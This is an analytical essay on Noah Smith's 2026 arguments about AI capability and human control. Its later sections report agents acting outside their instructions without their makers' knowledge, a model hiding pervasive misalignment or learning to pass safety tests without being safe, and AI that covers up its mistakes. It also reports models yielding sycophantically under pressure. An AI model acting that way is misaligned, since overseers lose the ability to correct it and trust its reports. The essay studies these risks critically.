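Brynjolfsson's harvest comes at the end of a J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers output while companies learn to use it, then raises it. Furman describes companies at each stage. Some have hired people to experiment with AI but have no results yet, most have barely started, and perhaps a tenth have made large gains. If the successful tenth produced 10% more per hour, another 30% of companies produced 2% less while they experimented, and the rest stayed the same, average productivity would rise by only 0.4%, assuming companies of equal size. AI can be extremely useful to the companies that have mastered it and hardly affect national figures, so small effects in 2026 don't rule out large ones in 2035.

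The boom has redirected a lot of money toward AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and construction spending on factories is down 22% in a year. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model to simulate the economy without the boom, and found that the buildout and the accompanying stock market gains had lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large", and left them out of the simulation.

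According to Huxiu, Smith expects AI agents to eventually decide where most of the planet's resources go. In 2026 a growing share of resources went to AI, but people made that choice and could change their minds. On 23 July, as investors worried that technology companies' spending was out of control, the seven largest US technology companies lost about $800 billion of market value, 冯 reports. Furman estimates that if the boom ended and the stock gains vanished, the US would lose about half a percentage point of growth in the following year, which is nowhere near a recession.

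### Why the world looks much the same

Smith wrote about this gap between AI's abilities and its effects in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a mid-2026 essay on Noahpinion. He says superintelligence is "certainly here", yet people still drive to work, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck. They are staying in their jobs longer. There are even slightly more long-distance truck drivers than there were ten years ago, though many people expected AI to replace them before mathematicians.

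One possible explanation is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, as Chollet's upper bound implies. Smith thinks this may be true, but gives three reasons AI could still have very large effects.

AI's most obvious advantage over humans is that it can be copied. The number of human minds depends on births, which are falling, while anyone with enough money can build another data center and run more agents. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. Robots would extend the advantage to physical work, and they wouldn't need to carry their intelligence with them, since a data center the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant.

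Smith also expects AI to pick up tacit knowledge, which people use but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. Smith says nobody at Zeiss could explain how the company does it, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. This is why no rival has managed to steal it. Chinese refiners of rare earths have a similar advantage after four decades of practice. But if an American refinery recorded everything its workers did, using smart glasses, gloves and sensors around the plant, AI could combine the recordings and suggest a series of small improvements.

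His third reason is the "cloud laws" from his reply to Chollet. He suggests that plasma, air turbulence or even economies, like language, might have regularities that AI could use without anyone writing a textbook about them.

The argument about copying is the strongest because companies already do it, as when OpenAI set thousands of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The argument about tacit knowledge is more speculative, because workers would have to agree to be recorded and a refinery can't test a new process faster than the chemicals react. Cloud laws clearly exist in language and perhaps in protein folding, but nobody knows how common they are.

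Smith's essay is about productivity, but his reasons also bear on control. Zeiss's employees have some power over the company because it can't make its mirrors without them, and they would lose much of that power if a recording could replace them. Cloud laws would create another problem, because an engineer could see that an AI's method worked without being able to judge why, and would have to either trust it or give up the benefit. People could therefore have less say over their work and technology even if AI had no ambitions of its own.

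Smith is more cautious about how fast the economy will change. In *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, a podcast interview with the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, he calls annual GDP growth of 20% unlikely in the next 20 years. His reasons are land use, regulation and the need to build physical things. For example, AI might invent a swarm of small robots that builds houses cheaply, but regulators might not allow it. He adds that even an infinite supply of films and apps would be a fairly modest part of what people consume.

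Economists can also underestimate a technology whose effects have already begun. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) recalls the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. A productivity boom based on information technology was already well under way by then.

### Institutions and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. The article, published on 10 November, announces their new nonprofit research organization, STABL. They sort opinions about AI by two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether anything outside AI will slow that transformation. Many chief executives of AI companies expect superintelligence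 to overcome every obstacle, and Kapoor and colleagues note that some of the industry's strongest critics agree. Other people recognize the obstacles but treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think that AI is transformative and that the obstacles are real, and they want to reform institutions rather than simply preserve them.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon may forget that clinical trials take years. People who point this out often end the discussion there, but Kapoor and colleagues think the useful next question is whether testing could be faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

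Electricity is the usual precedent. Rinehart (2026) explains in testimony for the Senate Banking Committee that factories had been built around one large engine, with belts carrying its power to the machines. Electric motors made a different kind of factory possible, but owners had to redesign the building and the work. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

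The 2026 economic figures fit this account much better than an instant transformation. They don't refute Smith, though, because he also expects a delay. His disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is more about what happens once institutions have adapted.

Some of the obstacles that slow AI's effects are decisions people make. A regulator who refuses to approve a drug has control over what AI's discoveries can do and can keep refusing, though competitors or impatient customers may push people to give up this kind of control. Other obstacles are only delays, such as the months it takes to find out whether a patient has recovered, which give people time but not necessarily control. Kapoor and colleagues want to remove obstacles that hold back useful technology, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also want society to be more resilient when AI causes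 harm, and they consider resilience the most neglected defense.

The researchers' position depends partly on AI remaining weaker at open-ended work. In their first tests, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models, so they may be among the first to find out whether this changes.

### Who can repair the machine

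In his February follow-up on Noahpinion, Smith fears that farm software will fail when too few people can still repair it. In this scenario, people lose control because they forget how to exercise it. He thinks programmers could be that scarce in ten years, and compares the danger to supply chains before Covid, which companies had stripped of spare stock and which were very efficient until something went wrong.

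In *The Machine Stops*, the Forster story behind the argument, people live alone in underground rooms, talk to each other through screens and depend on the Machine for food and air. The Machine deteriorates rather than rebels, and nobody alive understands the whole of it. People complain, and eventually learn that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the other parts, also needs repair.

Smith's evidence that skills are already eroding is a randomized trial by Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software developers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They all wrote code with Trio, but only a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Smith quotes this gap as "17%", but it is 17 percentage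 points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. The biggest difference was on questions about debugging, the skill a repairer would need. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The researchers assigned people at random, so AI is a much more likely cause of the gap than a difference in talent between the groups. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate this result. But the sample was small, and because the quiz followed immediately, the trial can't show what participants remembered a month later. It also tested how well people learned something new, while Smith's argument is about a whole society losing skills it already has. The loss wasn't inevitable either, since participants who asked the AI to explain ideas did better than those who just had it write the code.

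Smith's timetable looks too short if it depends on programmers retiring. If nobody new learned to program by hand and 4% of today's programmers left the profession every year, about two-thirds would still be working after ten years. They might be badly out of practice, but other professions have dealt with that. In 2013, for example, the US aviation regulator noticed more mistakes in manual flying and encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. Software companies could require similar practice, though they would have to pay programmers for hours in which they worked more slowly than AI.

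Smith's reassurance that another company's AI could do the repairs holds only if that AI doesn't depend on whatever has failed. If it does, people would be like Forster's characters, waiting for someone to mend the Mending Apparatus. Dependence like this makes some decisions impractical, though it doesn't by itself transfer any to AI. For example, a government may have the legal right to switch off an AI system but be unable to do so because its people would go hungry.

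### Agents outside their instructions

The companies that make AI did not always know what their agents were doing. From late August 2026, cases of agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. TechCrunch reported in September that unsecured OpenAI agents had posted 53 user images on the internet without the company's knowledge. OpenAI and METR investigated a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing entitled "Rogue AI" that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

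These were real failures of control, because nobody at the companies had chosen what the agents did. But people found out, investigated and responded. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. The companies sometimes learned of the problem late, which is less reassuring, because the same delay would help an agent that wanted to avoid correction.

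Anthropic had assessed such dangers in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In the report's main argument, the company says its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects all of its behavior without anyone noticing. Anthropic thinks it would probably prevent a catastrophe if it knew about a model's misalignment, or if the misalignment appeared only in certain situations. But it considers itself only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if the misalignment were both hidden and pervasive. The argument therefore relies heavily on such misalignment being rare. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

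METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

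An example with invented numbers shows why the reason matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has harmful hidden aims, a 50% chance that safeguards would then fail, and a 1% chance that the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe if both happen. The combined risk is 1 in 4,000. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 80. Better safeguards or training would lower the other two probabilities, but a company that relies on its models' limits for safety takes on more risk each time it makes the models more capable.

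This is close to Smith's point about pets. People were safe with the AI of July 2026 for much the same reason he was safe with his rabbit. Anthropic has since developed more capable models. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similar verdict on a separate danger, that AI might speed up its own development too much for people to manage. METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is of little use if the company and its reviewers can't tell when a model has crossed it.

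### Inspectors inside the laboratory

METR has since gained better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff would work inside the company with roughly the access its own employees have. Six of them received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It gave up the right to veto their reports but can still remove certain categories of information, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

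Unlike a bank examiner, though, who has legal authority, METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

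Gyges is right that METR can describe a danger but can't order Anthropic to do anything about it. But METR's reviews criticize Anthropic sharply, so it's hard to believe that friendship has made them useless. Their effect depends on whether anyone with more power than METR acts on them.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing". An auditor compares a company's claims with a standard, but AI companies' safety claims are too vague to check, and there is no agreed standard. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned to do well on safety tests without being safe. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that independent scientists can draw their own conclusions and rival companies can copy what works. The redactions in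 METR's November study show how difficult this will be. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, and an explanation of why AI is advancing quickly is likely to contain such information.

### The Pentagon and the pace of AI

The US government and Anthropic spent much of 2026 fighting over who sets the limits on Claude. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier out of defense contracts. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

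According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. But in August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

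In this dispute, the government worried that Anthropic had too much control over Claude, and Anthropic worried about what officials would do with it. Nobody argued that Claude would decide for itself how to fight a war. The case is good evidence that in 2026 powerful people expected to steer AI and thought control over it was worth fighting for. It also shows how some people could lose control to others before anyone loses it to AI. An army that wins the right to use AI without restrictions may then give the AI more freedom in order to keep up with an enemy that has done the same.

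The proposals to slow AI down are meant to avoid that sort of race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay that Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks every leading company to admit outside evaluators, partly so that the evaluators can verify any promise to limit the pace of development. Cotra writes that a number of researchers and industry leaders now consider the risk of losing control urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. She thinks that companies can do more on their own, but that lasting safety will probably require common technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally.

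AI companies might all prefer that every one of them slow down rather than none, but each would gain by speeding up while the others waited, and none can easily see what its rivals are doing. To enforce a speed limit, governments would also need something to measure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but according to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer. A speed limit based only on training compute would therefore miss some of the most capable models.

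The slower training in September shows that companies can hold back, at least briefly, after embarrassing incidents. A better test of human control would be whether companies and governments keep to a limit even when a company loses its lead or a government loses a military advantage, which none has done yet.

### Humans, some humans or nobody

"Out of our hands" could describe very different situations. People in general might keep control, with voters, courts, customers and regulators able to change what AI does. A few people might control AI and use it to rule everyone else. Or AI might carry on whatever any human being decided. The events of 2026 contain signs of all of these:

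| Who is in control | Signs of it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| People in general | Courts ruled on AI disputes, senators questioned experts, investors cut the value of AI companies, and employers still needed workers |
| A few people | Companies decided what to train and which evidence about it to publish, and the Pentagon refused any restrictions on its use of Claude |
| No human | Agents acted outside their instructions, sometimes without their makers' knowledge |

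The evidence is consistent with humans controlling AI, but very unequally. The agents' unauthorized actions were lapses that companies could still correct, while the privileges of the companies and the Pentagon are a normal part of how AI works today. Smith's essay is about humans losing control to AI, but in 2026 there was much better evidence that a few people controlled AI and most had little say. A commenter on Noahpinion argued that even perfectly obedient AI could let whoever commands it seize power, because it could run much of the economy and the armed forces.

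The fact that humans are in control now doesn't settle Smith's forecast, which reportedly extends over decades. Humans may be in control because they have built reliable ways to steer AI, in which case they could expect to stay in control as it improves. Or they may be in control because AI can't yet do without them, in which case they could have nearly complete control until shortly before they lose it. Jobs figures and court rulings would look much the same either way, but METR's review suggests that the second explanation was the more important one in July 2026.

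Human control today still matters for the forecast because it gives people time to improve their methods and agree on limits. Smith leaves this out when he uses the word "inevitably". He was less fatalistic on the podcast, where he said that if human society keeps control of what AI produces, he expects society to find ways to give everyone a good life. He is much less sure of this if AI "slips our harness", because people would then be the pets of an alien superintelligence.

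Smith also says to watch for AI systems being allowed to own assets in their own names. He thinks it would be a mistake to allow this before AI acts as if it wants property. Once it does, he would let it have some, because refusing at that point might lead to a war that people would lose.

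## Forecasts, surveys and Smith's change of mind

No measurement from 2026 can show who will control the 2040s, so any forecast rests partly on judgment. An opinion is useful evidence when its holder knows something others don't, reached it independently, or has made accurate predictions in the past. Smith has published opinions about AI and human survival since 2023, and they show which of his beliefs have changed and which have not.

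### "It's just a chatbot"

Smith wrote *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* for Noahpinion in early March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release. He was answering people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

Smith's first argument was that LLMs were not AGI. When a person talks well, we assume that the rest of human intelligence comes with it. He compared this to the old gag with a fake hand in a sleeve, where everyone assumes there is an arm attached. LLMs produced text when someone asked for it and did nothing else. They couldn't do physics, he wrote. (By the fall of 2026, GPT-6 Astra could do research calculations in physics.)

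He then listed six ways humanity could die out quickly, from nuclear war to environmental disaster, and found no plausible way for a chatbot to cause any of them. He argued that robots don't act by reading paragraphs, and that a chatbot that explained how to build a weapon would only do what a search engine does. If a smooth talker could persuade people to destroy themselves, he added, some cult leader or despot would manage it sooner or later without AI.

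Commenters on Noahpinion replied that nobody thought the LLMs of 2023 would end humanity, and that they were worried about how fast AI was improving. One asked whether people were supposed to start worrying about AGI only after someone had invented it. The objection was fair, because Smith had admitted that Yudkowsky didn't mean the products then on sale. Smith had described what LLMs did in early 2023, and most of his reassurance depended on LLMs not learning to do anything else.

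### The harmless stoner

By December 2025 Smith was willing to discuss superintelligence. Some AI safety researchers had drawn him into a conversation at a Christmas party and found his ideas new, which astonished him. In a post about the conversation, he grants that a superintelligence might kill everyone and that he knows of no law of nature that rules this out. But he doesn't think this is a good enough reason never to build one. He says people who reasoned that way about farming would have remained hunter-gatherers.

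Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes the most original part of the post, which answers the fear that a superintelligence would take all the world's land, water and energy. Economists usually assume that people always want at least a little more of something. Smith argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could give itself a "bliss point", at which it would want nothing more and become a "harmless stoner". He suggests giving fairly smart AI the ability to rewrite its goals, and putting data centers in space so that AI and people compete less for resources. He cites rich societies' shift in spending from goods to services as a sign that wants can level off.

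One weakness of the argument is that an AI that has made itself perfectly content has no reason to finish its customer's work, so the company that made it would probably replace it with one that hadn't. Still, the argument and Smith's belief that a clever enough AI would prefer peace explain why he was so calm. Shapira billed Smith as an optimist on his podcast, *Doom Debates*, when their first interview came out on 5 January 2026.

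### What changed after the tiger essay

The tiger essay appeared less than six weeks later, and readers wrote to ask what had changed Smith's mind. In the follow-up on Noahpinion, he replied that only his mood had changed, not his view on the essay's main theme. He had grown up on science fiction and had always expected something to replace humanity eventually, whether godlike AIs, a hive mind or modified humans. It seemed impossible to him that people were already as intelligent as anything could be. But he had imagined that the successors would be more or less part of the human family and probably on humanity's side.

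Smith would have accepted the essay's first conclusion, for some future date, without seeing the METR curve. The curve and his other evidence affected how soon he expected it. He had changed his mind about who would end up owning things, but on the broader question he was restating an old belief in a darker tone. The essay therefore shouldn't be counted as a case of a skeptic converted by the evidence of 2026.

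Smith's opinion of catastrophic risk did change. He now thinks that in 2023 he confused LLMs with chatbots. A chatbot is one way of using an LLM, and the same technology can write computer code, because code is also a language. Code is even easier to learn than human language, since a program either works or doesn't. Once an LLM can write and run code, it can act on the world instead of just talking to people. Nobody had made the necessary technical advances in early 2023, but Smith still calls his mistake "a big miss."

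Smith's greatest fear is that someone will use AI to engineer viruses deadly enough to end civilization. He thinks a robot uprising is worth planning for but not imminent, and neither that nor the failure of AI-written farm software is near the top of his list.

### Chatbot, genie, god

Smith explained the change in a second interview, which Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* page dates to 17 March 2026. He told Shapira that AI would pass through three stages: a chatbot, which only talks; a genie, which has great intelligence and can work alone for a long time but carries out other people's wishes; and a god, which has lasting aims of its own. Smith had spent years thinking about the god because Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had framed the question that way. After seeing what agents could do, he concluded that the genie would come first and that "a genie is more dangerous than a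 god".

He thinks so because a god would have little reason to kill people, whereas some people want to kill others, and an obedient genie would give them the means.

News of agents going off track therefore makes Smith less worried, for two reasons. First, an AI that doesn't always obey might refuse a monstrous order. He compares it to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Second, small failures alert society before a large one happens. Smith says governments rarely act on a danger they have only imagined. American officials, for example, began to watch fertilizer sales closely only after someone had used fertilizer in a bomb that killed well over a hundred people.

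By this reasoning, the incidents with OpenAI's agents in the late summer and fall of 2026 were good news. Smith's point about warnings holds up fairly well, since both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety. The comparison with Petrov is weaker, because an agent that ignores instructions is as likely to ignore good ones as bad ones. Smith's second most likely route to disaster is that an agent misunderstands what a person wanted.

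The three stages also make the tiger essay's second claim less immediate. A genie works for people, so while that stage lasts, people still decide humanity's future, though they may be the wrong people. AI could take over those decisions only at the later stage, and Smith told Shapira that his estimate of extinction from a "machine god" had hardly changed.

### From 1.5% to 10%

The title of Shapira's interview describes a tenfold jump in Smith's P(doom). In December Smith had put the chance of total extinction at 0.1%, and in March he put the chance of either extinction or the collapse of civilization at about 10%. He said that his December figure for collapse "maybe would have been one percent", so a tenfold increase is a fairer comparison than a hundredfold one, although it relies on a number he supplied afterward. He was not entirely consistent about his past views. When Shapira asked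 what he would have answered a year earlier, he first said about 10%, then explained that this assumed he had known how agents would turn out.

Smith expects some people to survive even the disasters that his 10% covers. Shapira proposed 5% for a collapse from which people never recover, but Smith declined to give a number, saying he didn't have "a good enough handle on it". About half an hour later, Shapira treated the 5% as Smith's own estimate.

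The 10% also leaves out the future that the tiger essay describes, in which people live on comfortably without deciding anything. Smith calls that future inevitable but doesn't count it as doom, so his P(doom) could fall to zero without affecting his claim that humanity no longer controls its destiny.

Smith explained that he got the 10% figure by questioning several of the best AI models. Their estimates started at about 1.5%. He then "badgered" them to take one danger after another into account until they reached 10%, and he couldn't get them to go much higher. He suspected that the models were reluctant to tell people that AI would kill them.

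Moving from 1.5% to 10% means moving from odds of about 1:66 to 1:9. To justify that, the considerations Smith raised would have to be about seven times as likely to be true in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't. But he raised only considerations that pointed toward doom. Models also tend to give way under pressure. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. A fairer test would have a second person press the same models in the other direction. If their estimates fell to 0.2%, the numbers would mostly reflect which way the models were pressed.

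Smith had two other reasons for choosing 10%. A 2023 study of forecasters had shown one cluster of answers near zero and another around 10%, and he thought people had "better act as if the ten percenters are right". This is a sensible rule for deciding how careful to be, but it isn't a reason to think the second cluster is correct. The models had also presumably learned from the writings of the same sorts of people, so their agreement with the study is not independent support. Smith's last reason was that he could imagine the disaster easily. Daniel Kahneman, whose work on small probabilities Smith mentions in the interview, also showed with Amos Tversky that people overestimate the chance of events that come easily to mind.

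The exact figure may not matter much for Smith's purposes. He told Shapira, whose own P(doom) is about 50%, that the difference between 10% and 50% didn't affect the direction policy should take. The same is arguably true of 1.5%, since few people would accept a 1.5% chance of losing civilization if they could reduce it without giving up much. In 2023 Smith would have said that the public was about as frightened as it should be, but he now thinks it isn't frightened enough. He also advises campaigners to decide which policy they want and then choose the warning most likely to bring it about. This advice is a reason to treat his own warnings with some care, although nothing in the interview suggests that he doesn't believe them.

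### Other people's odds

In September 2026, millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, prompted the attention. Huxiu reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. His estimate sounds similar to Smith's but is much more pessimistic, because it counts only extinction and only within ten years.

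Huxiu notes that AI companies have a motive to present themselves as the only people fit to guard a dangerous technology. That would be a reason to discount a company's press release, but a weaker reason to discount statements by someone who is resigning.

The wording of the question can change the answer a great deal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median researcher said 5%. The survey asked another group for the probability that people's inability to control AI would lead to the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability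 can't really be higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made the disaster seem more likely. (Smith didn't name his 2023 study, but this survey took place that fall.)

Professional forecasters have given much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament where specialists and superforecasters debated for months. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Their figures for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were 2.1% and 12%.

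| Whose estimate | What it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, December 2025 | Total extinction | 0.1% |
| Smith, March 2026 | Extinction or the collapse of civilization | About 10% |
| Shapira, March 2026 | A permanent end, with no survivors | About 50% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | More than 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
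| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |

Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but the dates for some earlier ones from the same people have passed. Dan Williams recalls that superforecasters in 2022 gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. By contrast, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of an intelligence explosion.

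A single miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the superforecasters also gave low odds to this year's Millennium proofs, which suggests they tend to underestimate how fast AI improves. This is a reason to raise their extinction figures somewhat, but not to replace them with Kokotajlo's. Extinction also depends on how people respond to the danger, and many people wrote scenarios in 2021, of which we remember the one that came true.

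The 2023 survey of AI researchers also bears on Smith's first claim, about ability. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap is another sign that the forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded.

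Even the earlier date is much later than Smith's "next couple of years", but both milestones are much stricter than his title. They include physical work, and a single task or occupation that AI still couldn't do would be enough to delay them. The researchers also answered more than two years before his essay, when AI had not yet won gold at the Olympiad. The forecasts count somewhat against a stronger reading of his claim, in which AI soon surpasses people at everything they do.

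None of these surveys asked whether humanity would survive but lose control, as Smith predicts in his second claim. Grace and colleagues came closest, but they combined disempowerment with extinction in one question. A researcher who expected humanity to end up like the gorillas, protected and powerless, would have had to decide whether that was "severe" enough to count.

### Replies to the essay

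Few people published replies to the tiger essay itself. Its paywall may be one reason, since most readers could read the passage about the tiger but not the one about the settlers. Shapira discussed the follow-up instead, and Dan Williams, who covers much of the same ground, doesn't mention Smith.

The most favorable published response, from Huxiu seven months later, accepts both of Smith's claims. It supports the first with the opinions of Tyler Cowen and Sam Altman. Cowen, an economist, said that the best AI models were better economists than he was and that he could no longer stump them. Altman, asked in 2025 whether he felt threatened by a world where humans aren't the smartest, said he didn't think he was smarter than o3 and wasn't worried about it. Cowen is well placed to judge answers to economic questions, but an economist's job also includes deciding which questions to ask.

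Huxiu ends more hopefully than its account of Smith suggests. It advises people to keep asking questions, keep doubting and do what AI can't, such as take responsibility. This may be good advice, but it doesn't explain how humanity would regain control of its destiny.

The critical replies came mostly from readers commenting on Smith's follow-up on Noahpinion. One wrote that AI still couldn't solve complex problems at work without a person heavily involved, although that might change in five or ten years. Another was more worried about the people who run AI, arguing that once machines can do all the work, ordinary people become a cost to those in charge instead of a source of profit.

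Another reader feared a dystopia run by the "pointy haired boss", the incompetent manager in the *Dilbert* comic strip. In this scenario, people put AI in charge of everything, and it tries hard to please them and covers up its mistakes while everything slowly stops working. The reader conceded that human bosses already behave like this and the world hasn't ended. People would be handing control to something no smarter than they are, so Smith's second claim could come true even if his first is wrong.
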